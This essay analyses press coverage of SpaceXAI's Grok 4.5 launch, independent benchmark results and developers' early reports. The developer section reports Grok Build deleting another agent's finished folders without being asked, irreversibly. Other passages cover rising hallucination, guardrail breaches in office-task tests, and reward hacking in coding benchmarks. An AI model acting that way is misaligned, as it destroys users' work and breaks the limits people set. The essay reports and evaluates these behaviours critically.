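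The Next Web's *Musk’s SpaceXAI ships ‘Opus-class’ Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic* also led with price. "Cost is the pitch", the outlet wrote, and it described Musk as betting that a cheaper model could win business while trailing the best ones on raw power. The report drew openly on Axios and Bloomberg, but where Axios had described Opus as Anthropic's top model family "until recently", The Next Web wrote "Anthropic’s top Opus family". This made a comparison with Anthropic's second-best line look like a comparison with its best. Further down, The Next Web did report that Grok 4.5 did not beat its rivals' largest and latest models.

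Reporters differed in how far they distanced themselves from the price claims. In the headline of its launch report, The Information described the companies as "touting" lower costs than rivals, which attributed the claim to them. Taiwan's TechNews headlined its report *SpaceXAI 發表 Grok 4.5 新模型，token 效率達同級模型二倍* (2026), stating that the model's token efficiency was twice that of models in its class without indicating that the figure was SpaceXAI's own.

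### Cursor, business customers and speed

Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) focused more on where people could use the model. Grok 4.5 had become the default in Grok Build, which also handles Excel, PowerPoint and Word tasks, and was available in all of Cursor's plans. Engadget attributed most performance claims to SpaceXAI, using phrases such as "the company says". The exception was a launch demonstration, an interactive simulation of the solar system, which Engadget reported as fact that Grok 4.5 could produce from a single prompt. That may well be true, but SpaceXAI chose the example, so it does not show how often the model succeeds.

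Begeek's *Grok 4.5 arrive chez SpaceXAI, premier modèle entraîné avec Cursor* (2026) made much the same points for French readers two days later. Begeek thought the launch mattered mainly because SpaceXAI had put the model straight into its coding agent, giving programmers a new tool immediately and not just a demonstration. The site also warned readers that access in Europe was still to come.

Axios concluded that SpaceXAI was presenting Grok as a serious and cheaper contender for business use, even though it trailed its competitors' best models. Axios also raised a problem that the company's pitch had left out. SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.5 with the same computing capacity that it was leasing to Anthropic and Google, and as its own needs grew, it might have to choose between using that capacity for its own models and renting it out. The Next Web repeated the point, though SpaceX had described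 this in its prospectus as a problem for later.

Trade publications described the model to suit their own readers. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) was written for Canadian lawyers and credited Bloomberg. SpaceXAI and Cursor did intend the model for legal work, among other uses, but "legal-focused" is misleading because they built it mainly for coding and tested it mostly on that. The subheading added that the model could handle finance and coding "as well", which reverses the order of priorities.

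Semafor gave little weight to the benchmarks, which it said gave only "some vague sense of capability", but was impressed by how fast the two companies had moved. They had begun working together in April, and SpaceX had confirmed the purchase less than a month before the launch. In Semafor's account, Musk had nearly caught up with the best models by 2025, then lost focus and realized late that he needed a product through which his model could act as an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had built such products, while SpaceX had to buy one.

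Readers can check the dates behind Semafor's emphasis. SpaceX announced the arrangement with Cursor on 21 April and released the model 11 weeks later. But the 11 weeks measure the age of the partnership, not how long the model took to make, and xAI may have begun work on the base model well before April.

### Clubic's "xAI isn't dead"

The French outlet Clubic published *xAi n'est pas mort* (2026), or "xAI isn't dead", at 14:32 Paris time on launch day, 8 July, several hours before Grok 4.5 was released. The headline was not a verdict on the model, though it can look like one in hindsight, because the model was not yet public.

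Clubic's headline was a response to observers who had written off Musk's ambitions in AI after months of turmoil. The outlet wrote that a new model was nevertheless on its way, built with Cursor's data. This was true, and it showed that the company was still making models. But that proved fairly little, since anyone who had read SpaceX's prospectus already knew that xAI had not given up.

Clubic signalled that it was relying on others. It put the comparison with Claude Opus in quotation marks and wrote that the two companies "s'apprêteraient" (were reportedly preparing) to launch the model, using the conditional mood that French journalists use for unconfirmed information. But its headline quoted Musk a little loosely, changing his "Opus-class" to "au niveau de Claude Opus" ("on the level of Claude Opus"), which is a stronger claim.

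In the more original part of its article, Clubic wrote that "la vraie question n'est pas technique" (the real question isn't technical). According to a summary of the article, the issue was what Cursor would lose by ceasing to be neutral. Cursor's customers could choose among models from competing companies, and one of those companies was about to own it. Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor had any reason to raise this issue on launch day.

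Five weeks later, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) told a similar story of recovery with better evidence than Clubic, which had only an announcement to cite in July. By the time Axios published, the follow-up model, Grok 4.6, had scored about level with the strongest version of GPT-5.6 on an independent composite benchmark.

### Copies and translations

Quite a lot of the coverage, across many languages, repeated the same few texts, which can look like agreement among many observers. Even within English, local American radio stations carried Reuters' reports on their websites, and OODA Loop's *Musk’s SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* reproduced Axios's opening almost word for word.

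Borrowing between outlets is easiest to trace in the Chinese reports of 9 July. Fan's *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5* (樊, 2026), a two-paragraph brief for the business outlet Yicai, appeared at 07:05. The portal Phoenix carried it within the hour under Yicai's Chinese name (第一财经, 2026). At 08:35 the website of National Business Daily ran the same headline and nearly the same sentences about the model, which it credited to another outlet, Jiemian (每经网, 2026). A phrase about adding legal and financial services to the model's target uses appears in both the Yicai and National Business Daily texts, and also in NetEase Tech's report from 03:37 that morning. Whichever outlet wrote it first, the four pages are not independent accounts.

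NetEase Tech's report has much in common with Bloomberg's. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Grok 4.5, unlike Cursor's earlier models, was also meant for legal and financial work and had new cybersecurity features. Without naming a source, NetEase Tech made the same contrast and added that SpaceXAI was looking for customers on Wall Street. It may have worked from Bloomberg's text, although some of the details were also in Cursor's announcement.

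In *SpaceXAI联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5，面向编程与智能体任务*, TMTPost (钛媒体) used a long clause about the delay of GPT-5.6 that matched Yicai's almost character for character. Unlike Yicai, which did not mention benchmarks, TMTPost stated that Grok 4.5 comprehensively surpassed Opus 4.8 on key tests. That was wrong, since Opus 4.8 had won two of the four tests in SpaceXAI's original charts. TMTPost also called Grok 4.5 the company's first model trained specifically for coding and agent tasks, overlooking grok-code-fast-1.

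Translations sometimes preserved the caution of the original coverage, as in *SpaceXAI випускає Grok 4.5, що Ілон описує як «модель класу Opus»* (Sizov [Сизов], 2026), a Ukrainian version of the launch report by the American site TechCrunch. It said that the model could "allegedly" do its work at lower cost, that its efficiency would be a great advantage if it held up in real use, and that its price was competitive if its abilities matched SpaceXAI's rhetoric. Wheatley's report for SiliconANGLE follows the same order as TechCrunch's, with the same "workhorse" description and the same two posts by Musk. Either Wheatley drew on TechCrunch's article or two reporters working from one announcement made very similar choices.

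The French reports added the most to the English-language coverage. Clubic raised a question about Cursor's neutrality, and Le Monde Informatique included an outside test.

### What evidence the reports used

Nearly all the reporters relied on the same few sources: SpaceXAI's announcement and charts, Cursor's blog post, and two posts by Musk. The coverage differed mainly in how clearly reporters told readers this.

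| Report | Main emphasis | Source given for performance claims | Evidence on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Business use and price | SpaceXAI and Musk | SpaceXAI's chart |
| Engadget | Cursor and Grok Build | SpaceXAI, except for the solar system demonstration | SpaceXAI's announcement |
| The Next Web, launch report | Price | SpaceXAI and Musk | SpaceXAI's chart, by way of Axios |
| Wheatley | Price | SpaceXAI and Musk, with "if true" | SpaceXAI's benchmark results |
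| Le Monde Informatique | Challenge to rivals, then cost | SpaceXAI and Artificial Analysis | An outside coding test |
| NetEase Tech | Catching up | – | None beyond the intended uses |
| Yicai | The product and GPT-5.6's delay | – | None |
| TMTPost | Speed, price and benchmarks | None for the claim about Opus 4.8 | Unnamed "key" benchmarks |
| Sizov | Musk's comparison with Opus | SpaceXAI and Musk, with doubts | SpaceXAI's benchmark results |

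The news agencies and daily papers were also careful to attribute claims to SpaceXAI. In the Reuters launch report, Singh wrote that SpaceXAI was "calling" Grok 4.5 its most intelligent model. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal used "says" in its headline. Constellation Research, by contrast, stated on launch day as its own judgment that the model was on a par with Opus 4.8. That was a defensible reading of the scores, but it relied on charts that SpaceXAI had put together.

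Attributing a claim to a company keeps an outlet from repeating a falsehood as fact, but it tells readers little more than that the company thinks well of its own product. Axios, Engadget and The Next Web cited no outside test in their launch reports, though they had hardly any time to find one. SpaceXAI's charts did not yet credit Artificial Analysis, so even reporters who studied them could have missed its part in the results.

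Le Monde Informatique published its article on 9 July, a day after the launch, and gave readers a better idea of how good Grok 4.5 was than launch-day reports did. It reported Artificial Analysis's finding that Grok 4.5, running in Grok Build, came slightly behind Fable 5 and level with GPT-5.5 on coding, at less than half of GPT-5.5's cost per task. It also quoted Anand Joshi, who runs the market research firm JP Data. He found the benchmarks impressive but thought it was too early to tell whether the model would make a major difference, and expected developers to decide that in time.

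### Luna, Thursday and the Cursor deal

SiliconANGLE and The Next Web both wrote in their headlines that Grok 4.5 undercut OpenAI. It did undercut GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's cheaper Luna had the same output price as Grok 4.5 and half the input price. The Next Web's article listed Luna's prices and said that Grok undercut "the priciest rivals", which is accurate and should have been the headline. Engadget gave the prices of both Sol and Luna without drawing a conclusion. Neither headline limited its claim to OpenAI's stronger models, though Luna is arguably too weak to be a fair comparison.

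Le Monde Informatique made a different pricing mistake, which worked against SpaceXAI. It wrote that Anthropic's most advanced models could cost up to $5 for input and $25 for output, but those were the prices of Opus 4.8. Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, cost twice as much. Grok 4.5's discount against Fable 5 was therefore larger than the article's figures implied, though the performance gap was larger too.

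Washington Examiner's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolls out new model* reported that OpenAI had released its "new ChatGPT model" on Wednesday 8 July. Most people would have taken this to mean GPT-5.6, but Axios, Yicai and The Next Web all reported that OpenAI was releasing that model widely on Thursday. OpenAI presented GPT-Live on Wednesday, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. If the Examiner meant GPT-Live, "same day" was right, but a voice model was not much of a competitor for a coding model.

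The reports also disagreed about why GPT-5.6 was arriving only now. Axios and The Next Web described a limited or staggered release at the request of the Trump administration. The Chinese briefs said the release was postponed after the US government raised national security concerns about misuse. Their account overlaps with the other but omits the limited release that Axios described.

Grok 4.5's release date confused some outlets. Musk had posted that the model would be available to the public "tomorrow". Clubic took this to mean Thursday, and The Next Web reported that the model was already live but that a wider public release would follow on Thursday. The most likely explanation is the time difference. The number in the post's web address encodes when it was posted, which was about 06:20 UTC on 8 July. That was Wednesday morning in Paris but 11:20 on Tuesday night in California, where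 "tomorrow" meant Wednesday, the day SpaceXAI released the model.

The most common error concerned SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which several outlets treated as complete. SpaceX had exercised its option on 16 June, but the acquisition took effect only on 14 August, according to Verdict (2026), so SpaceX did not yet own Cursor at the launch. Axios described Grok 4.5 as the first release since SpaceXAI had gone public and acquired Cursor. The Washington Examiner used almost the same sentence, as did The Next Web, although it correctly wrote a few lines later that SpaceX had "agreed to buy" the startup. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* and Taiwan's TechNews also treated the purchase as complete. In June, The Decoder had contradicted itself by reporting both that SpaceX had "formally closed" the deal and that it expected to close it in the third quarter.

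Several outlets correctly described SpaceX's purchase of Cursor as pending. Peers called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary", Yicai wrote that SpaceX had announced a purchase, and Clubic and Constellation Research both wrote that the deal was expected to close in the third quarter.

Engadget described the April arrangement as a choice between investing $10 billion in Cursor and buying it for $60 billion, and wrote that the companies had "yet to reveal their decision". SpaceX had announced its decision more than three weeks earlier. The $10 billion was also what SpaceX would have owed if it chose not to buy Cursor, not an investment. Missing the announcement affected the article's argument, which invited readers to judge from Grok 4.5 whether the two companies worked well together, as if the model were a trial run before SpaceX decided.

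## What independent benchmarks found

The outside test that Le Monde Informatique cited came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same benchmarks on models from many companies. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) came out on launch day, so the firm presumably had early access to the model. The results supported much of what SpaceXAI claimed about coding and cost, but showed that Grok 4.5 guessed far more often than its predecessor on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

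### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines a range of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 on 16 June, with three tests of agents making up half of the score. The largest, at 20%, was GDPval-AA, in which models carry out tasks from many occupations and a panel of other AI models compares the results in pairs. Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test that SpaceXAI also used, counted for 16%, and a test of customer service at a bank for 14%. The other half covered science, difficult exam questions, long documents and factual recall.

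Grok 4.5 scored 54, behind only Fable 5 (60), Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). That put it ahead of all of Google's models and every model that anyone can download and run. It came first on the banking test, though it completed only 33% of the tasks. On GDPval-AA, its Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons, was 1543, against 1600 for Opus 4.8. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judges would prefer Opus's work about 58% of the time.

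By 17 July, three models had overtaken Grok 4.5, moving it from fourth place to seventh although its score had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported scores of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 55 for GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle version of OpenAI's new family.

Grok 4.5 scored 54 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, 16 points more than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, scored on the same version. Grok 4.3's earlier published score of 53 is not comparable because it came from an older version of the index. For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis dropped an instruction-following test on which the leading models had become too hard to tell apart, and replaced two of the agent tests with harder ones. Grok 4.3's score on the new version was 38.

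### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis scores coding separately and tests each model together with a harness. According to its *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, the Coding Agent Index had three equally weighted parts in July, and agents attempted every task three times. One part was Terminal-Bench. Another, SWE-Atlas-QnA, consists of questions about how existing software works, which an agent can answer only by tracing the code.

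The third part, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to the research group Epoch AI. To keep the answers out of training data, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. For each task it also wrote a program that checks how the finished software behaves, so an agent can pass with a solution that differs from Datacurve's own.

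Grok 4.5 scored 76 on the index in Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and one point below Fable 5 in Claude Code. One point is equivalent to three or four DeepSWE tasks, so the three agents were practically tied. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 did well on all three parts, particularly Terminal-Bench.

This was SpaceXAI's best independent result, but it applies only to Grok 4.5 in the company's own harness. The model had done noticeably worse on DeepSWE when Datacurve ran every model in a shared harness. Artificial Analysis also had no systematic check for reward hacking in July. In August, with version 1.4 of the index, it began giving zero to attempts that had cheated, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The rivals' July scores also lacked this check, so the July results don't show whether it would have changed the ranking.

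### Cost per task

The three agents differed much more in cost. Artificial Analysis calculated each agent's cost from the tokens it used and the makers' published prices, including discounts for cached input. The last column below shows the cost of a task divided by the tokens used.

| Agent | Coding Agent Index | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 76 | $2.49 | 1.9 million | $1.31 |
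| GPT-5.5 in Codex | about 76 | $5.07 | 6.2 million | $0.82 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 77 | $11.80 | 7.2 million | $1.64 |

GPT-5.5 cost 2.0 times as much per task as Grok 4.5, and Fable 5 cost 4.7 times as much. (Artificial Analysis gave Grok's cost as $2.59 elsewhere in the same article, which would make the ratios 2.0 and 4.6.)

Artificial Analysis attributed Grok 4.5's low cost to both low prices and low token use. Compared with GPT-5.5, however, the whole saving came from using fewer tokens. Grok 4.5's list prices were more than 60% lower, but its average cost per million tokens was higher, at $1.31 compared with $0.82 for GPT-5.5. At that rate, Grok 4.5 would have cost about $8 per task if it had used as many tokens as GPT-5.5.

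The likely reason is that SpaceXAI gave a smaller discount than its competitors on cached input, which is much of what users pay for when they run an agent. Its higher prices for very long requests may also have affected the cost of some tasks.

Caching also narrowed the cost gap with Fable 5. In the list-price example given earlier, with equal token use and no caching, Fable 5 cost nearly six times as much as Grok 4.5. It also used 3.8 times as many tokens in the coding tests. Multiplying the two gives a cost ratio of about 22, but the measured ratio was less than five. A company could therefore estimate its bill better by running some of its own tasks through each agent, because an estimate based on list prices alone could be too high or too low.

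On the broader Intelligence Index, Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $2.75 for Fable 5. Its output of about 14,000 tokens per task cost about 8 cents at $6 per million, so most of the total was for input. Opus 4.8 produced at least 2.5 times as many output tokens. This is good independent evidence for SpaceXAI's claim of token efficiency, though the company's own figure, from a different test, was 4.2 times.

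All these ratios have caveats. Artificial Analysis ran the rivals at their "max" or "xhigh" effort settings, and they would have been cheaper, though probably weaker, at lower ones. Many developers also pay a monthly subscription rather than by the token. Grok 4.5 lost its place as the cheapest capable model a day later with the release of GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index at $0.21 per task.

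### More knowledge and more guessing

Artificial Analysis measures factual recall with a test called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can answer a question or decline. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%.

These results can both be true because the second figure is the share of wrong guesses among only the questions a model did not get right. Converting both rates to counts per 100 questions makes the change clearer.

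| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 |

Grok 4.5 declined to answer far less often than Grok 4.3. Its broader knowledge led to more correct answers, but it also gave more wrong ones because it attempted many questions it should have declined. Artificial Analysis said this was common in larger models, and Grok 4.5 was about three times the size of Grok 4.3.

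Part of the increase comes from dividing wrong answers by a smaller number of missed questions. If Grok 4.5 had learned the answers to 17 questions that Grok 4.3 declined and had otherwise behaved the same way, it would still have made 16 wrong guesses, but out of 48 missed questions instead of 65, and its hallucination rate would have been 34%. The rest of the rise, from 34% to 54%, comes from ten additional wrong answers per 100 questions.

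Handy AI wrote that Grok 4.5 had become more than twice as willing to bluff, which is accurate for the questions it couldn't answer. But when Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 did give an answer, each was wrong about a third of the time, so their answers were about equally trustworthy. Users of Grok 4.5 would get more answers and more errors, with fewer warnings that it didn't know.

Grok 4.5's extra knowledge and extra guessing had little effect on its Intelligence Index score of 54. Accuracy counted for 8% of the score and avoiding hallucination for 4%, so the knowledge added about 1.4 points and the guessing subtracted about 1.2. Readers who saw only the overall score could not have known that the model guessed more.

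The guessing matters less in coding than in legal work, because an invented function name usually makes the program fail with an error message the agent can use to fix it, while an invented contract clause produces no error message. Handy AI thought the rate ruled the model out for most of the financial, legal and research work SpaceXAI was advertising. That is fair for questions the model answers from memory, which is what AA-Omniscience tests, but too sweeping for tasks where the model works from documents it is given.

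Grok 4.5 answered 26% of all AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly. SpaceXAI reported in its model card that only 0.98% of the model's answers were unsupported, so the company's own questions were presumably much easier.

The new model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, also shrank from 1 million tokens in Grok 4.3 to 500,000, or roughly 750 pages. An agent rarely needs that much in a single step, and the higher price above 200,000 tokens would discourage using it anyway. The smaller window mattered mainly to developers who had been giving Grok 4.3 an entire large codebase in one request.

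### Guardrail violations

Handy AI also reported that Grok 4.5 broke guardrails 0.63 times per task, which it called the highest rate in the comparison. The figure comes from AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Zapier. Agents attempt 657 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives the agent must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that are true at the start and that the agent must not break. A guardrail might require an agent to leave other customers' records unchanged while it updates one.

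Grok 4.5 did break more guardrails than Opus 4.8, which averaged 0.55 per task. But Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), published two days before Grok 4.5 came out, reported 0.66 for GPT-5.5 and 1.26 for the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus. Grok 4.5 was therefore unremarkable among the leading models on this measure, and Handy AI's description is true only if the comparison is limited to Anthropic's models.

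The number of violations is also hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agent did. Gemma 3 27B, an old and small model, has the best violation rate (0.00) on the test's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, probably because it did very little. The main score accounts for both work and violations. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a task earns nothing if the agent breaks even one guardrail. Grok 4.5 scored 51.4% on this measure, ahead of Fable 5 (48.6%) and Opus 4.8 (48.5%).

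That was a strong result, but 0.63 violations per task is still about five broken rules in every eight tasks. Handy AI's advice to keep the model away from live financial and customer systems was reasonable, and it applied to the competing models too.

### Voters and professional tasks

Grok 4.5 did much worse on Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two models without knowing which is which, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a summary by the Japanese bank MUFG, lists Grok 4.5 as 33rd for text on 23 July. Opus 4.8 was 13th with extended reasoning and 22nd without it. Grok 4.20, an older model, also ranked higher than Grok 4.5, at 20th.

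This ranking reflects which answers people like, which is only loosely related to coding ability. Voters placed Opus 4.6 second, well above the newer Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol was only 11th. SpaceXAI had built Grok 4.5 mainly for long programming jobs, which a voter comparing two replies does not see. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site started a separate ranking for agents in June, based on signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. Still, the text result counts against "Opus-class" if the term is read as a claim about general quality.

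Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* lists another low result, a score of 44.7% on the testing company's Vals Index, which put the model 37th out of 45. The model did better on another test, SkillsBench, where it came second of 35. Finance makes up about half of the Vals Index and coding more than a third, with small shares for law and tax, according to Vals AI's published formula. The index therefore covers much of the professional work for which SpaceXAI was promoting the model.

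However, the ranking is probably better evidence of how quickly Grok 4.5 aged than of how it compared with its rivals at its July launch. The formula includes Terminal-Bench 4, a harder test that Artificial Analysis adopted only in September, and many of the 45 models are probably newer than Grok 4.5.

### Testing "Opus-class"

Opus 4.8 was the newest Opus model at the time, so comparing Grok 4.5 with it is the stricter test of Musk's phrase. The table compares the two models on independent benchmarks. Grok 4.5's AutomationBench-AA figures come from Handy AI.

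| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | 54 | 56 | Opus |
| GDPval-AA, Elo rating | 1543 | 1600 | Opus |
| AutomationBench-AA | 51.4% | 48.5% | Grok |
| Guardrail violations per task | 0.63 | 0.55 | Opus |
| Arena text ranking, 23 July | 33rd | 13th or 22nd | Opus |
| Cost per Intelligence Index task | $0.31 | $1.80 | Grok |

No Opus model placed above Grok 4.5 on the Coding Agent Index, where each model ran in a particular harness. But Opus 4.8 scored six points higher than Grok 4.5 on the version of DeepSWE that ran all models in the same harness.

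The benchmarks support the "Opus-class" claim well for work done by agents, particularly in Grok Build. Opus 4.8 was usually a little better, but the differences were small and Grok 4.5 won some of the comparisons. Arena users' votes don't support the claim for ordinary chat, even against the older Opus 4.7, which ranked third and sixth there.

Musk had also called the model faster, more token-efficient and cheaper. The evidence for the last two is much stronger than the evidence for equal quality. Grok 4.5 cost about a sixth as much as Opus 4.8 per Intelligence Index task, a gap too large for different effort settings to explain easily. Handy AI cited an independent speed measurement of roughly 90 tokens per second, slightly above the 80 SpaceXAI had advertised. A model that generates tokens quickly and uses fewer of them should normally finish sooner, but tokens per second do not measure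 the time an agent spends running tests or correcting its mistakes.

### From test tasks to a real codebase

Benchmark percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks, and designers choose tasks that can separate the current models. A score of 76 therefore does not mean that Grok 4.5 could do 76% of a programmer's work. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5* gives the model 81.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the 83.3% SpaceXAI had reported, but only 10.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, or about 21 of 198 attempts. Both tests consist of command-line jobs in similar fields, but the newer one is much harder.

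Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can handle, describes its own tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. It compares doing them to working as a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project. A developer on an established codebase has to know things that an agent may not find in the files, such as why an odd piece of code is there, which customer depends on it and what the team decided last year.

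METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks the result. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or create trouble for the next developer. None of the three parts of the July Coding Agent Index measured these problems. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with a test of whether the people who maintain a project would accept the change.

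Models with nearly equal coding scores can differ widely on bigger jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of complete freelance projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. It does not list Grok 4.5. GPT-5.5, which Grok 4.5 had matched on coding, scored within about a point of Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many of the freelance projects. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the freelance work is not all programming and the agents used different software around the models.

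## What developers found when they used it

Programmers began trying Grok 4.5 on their own work within hours of its release. Their reports cover things the July benchmarks mostly left out, such as whether the code is easy to maintain and whether an agent leaves other people's files alone. But most describe a single attempt in the first week or so, and people who write up a new model tend to be pleased or annoyed with it. The most useful reports name the task, the competing models and the number of tries.

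### Three apps from three prompts

TryAI, a company that sells access to AI models, published one of the more orderly comparisons on launch day. *We made Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, and Claude build the same apps* (2026) gave Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 the same three prompts. Each prompt asked for a single-file browser app: a 3D Rubik's Cube that scrambles and solves itself, a sandbox in which hundreds of particles swirl around heavy objects, and the brick-breaking game Breakout. Each model had one attempt at each app, plus a retry if nothing appeared.

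Both Claude models produced a working cube on the first attempt. Grok 4.5's first page had a title and buttons but no cube, and its retry produced a clean, colorful one. GPT-5.5 drew a single dark face, which counted as something on the screen, so it got no retry. The rule therefore favored Grok's complete failure over GPT-5.5's partial one. In the sandbox round, all four models' entries worked, and TryAI chose GPT-5.5's as the winner for its looks.

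TryAI also measured speed and cost. The developer Addy Osmani's *Notes on Grok 4.5* reports that in the build-off, Grok 4.5 ran at about 110 tokens per second, well above the 80 SpaceXAI had advertised, and had the lowest cost per reply. Measuring cost by reply slightly favors Grok 4.5, because it needed two replies to draw a cube.

TryAI posted the finished apps, so anyone can run them and check its conclusions. It sells access to all four models, so it gains from the comparison whichever one wins. The larger problem is that TryAI ran each model only once, and a model that failed on one cube in five would still look perfect in most such trials. Writing one new file from scratch is also quite different from changing existing software over many steps, which is what SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 to do.

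### The deleted folders

AIX Caijing, a Chinese business publication, tested Claude Code and Grok Build on a real computer. TMTPost published its report on 10 July as *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了* ("Grok 4.5 and Claude 4.8 started 'fighting' in my computer"). The tester asked both agents to do five tasks, and told each to create a folder on the desktop and save its results there.

Claude Code went first. It made a folder called "ability test" and finished three subfolders. When Grok Build started, it found the folder, took it over and deleted the subfolders without being asked. Claude Code discovered the loss after all the tasks were done, complained and rebuilt the files.

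Grok Build then wrote an apology, according to which it had not checked whose folder it was, had mistaken finished work for half-finished work, and had used a kind of deletion that can't be undone. Claude accepted the apology on condition that Grok kept to its new rules, such as asking about ownership when it finds a folder with the same name. AIX Caijing opened with this exchange, but the apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not the explanation is correct.

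The deletion is much better evidence. The test setup did make a mistake more likely, since two agents were sharing a desktop and apparently a folder name. But the setup was realistic, because a developer's computer is full of work that an agent did not create.

| Task | What the agents produced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown to the end of the working day | Grok's looked better. Claude's had better sound, presets and jokes | Tie |
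| Game of catching coffee and dodging the boss | Grok's had levels and about three times as much code | Grok |
| Five slides on China's new-energy car market | Both drew the required diagram and marked uncertain figures | Tie |
| Four questions on SpaceX's prospectus | Both answered correctly. Grok gave more exact page references, Claude explained more | Tie |
| Logic puzzle about liars | Both solved it | Tie |

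Grok Build was slightly ahead on the results alone, but AIX Caijing reported an overall win for Claude after it asked the two models to judge each other and both chose Claude. Grok's one win is also doubtful, because AIX Caijing marked Claude's game down for not letting the player drag the character with the mouse, when the prompt had asked for arrow keys.

The prospectus task is more informative. Artificial Analysis had found that Grok 4.5 often guessed when it answered from memory, but it invented no numbers when working from this document of nearly 400 pages. One question was about the cost of a single Starship launch, and the prompt included an instruction to say if the document did not disclose it. That made the honest answer easier to give than in ordinary use.

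### Bugs in code that passes its tests

The programmer Forrest Knight tested Grok 4.5 on four coding jobs in a 27-minute video. YouTube Summaries' *Grok 4.5 (Cursor) Coding Review* (2026) describes them, although it calls the rival models by the names of older versions. Knight had been moving a screen recorder from Mac to Linux, and Claude Code had failed six or seven times to repair its broken preview. Grok 4.5 fixed it within minutes. Knight also gave each agent one attempt at a lawn-mowing game. Grok wrote all of it in Rust, the programming language Knight had specified, while Claude Code made a better-looking game but built the visible part in other languages.

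In another job, a tool for managing Java versions, Grok's code passed all 24 tests but still had a bug. It compared version numbers as text, so it would treat "209.9" as newer than "209.11" because 9 comes after 1. Knight also found that the model had written its own comparison code even though the project already contained a package for this, and that it had left an unused field in a link-shortening program.

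Most of the other reports that describe a specific task come from the Grok 4.5 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, which grew to more than 1,400 comments. One developer's personal benchmark was to remove Tailwind, a styling framework, from a web app that was a few years old. Grok did it quickly and cheaply. Handy AI retold this as a job Opus had been struggling with, but the developer had named Opus 4.6, which was two versions out of date. Osmani cited the same job, so a reader of all three could easily mistake one person's result for three.

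Another commenter had spent over three hours on a production fault with Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The next day, Grok 4.5 diagnosed and fixed it in under 30 minutes. The conditions favored Grok, which ran at high effort while Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, ran at medium. The developer probably also knew more about the fault by then. A third commenter tried a legal task and found the result comparable to Opus, at about the level of a law student's draft.

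Matt Holt, who created the web server Caddy, was building a bike computer app for the iPhone and found Grok the best of three models. He said Claude gave up on a native app and made a web page instead. Several iPhone developers replied that they had never seen Claude do this and asked which version he had used. One thing that impressed Osmani was the app's use of Apple's native tools, although Holt had insisted on them.

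One user asked Grok to fold a few helper functions into the code that called them, a change of about 10 lines. The model rewrote half of the modules involved, and the user called it "borderline unusable".

### Fast and cheap, mostly

Developers agreed most widely on speed and price. Osmani wrote that at this speed "you stop tabbing away while it thinks". Every's *From Doing to Tending* (2026), a newsletter for people who work with AI, called the model "fast, cheap, and finally useful". Theo, a well-known programming commentator, found it "REALLY well priced" after extensive testing, according to Latent Space's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, first Opus-class model post Cursor acquisition* (2026), a roundup of posts on X.

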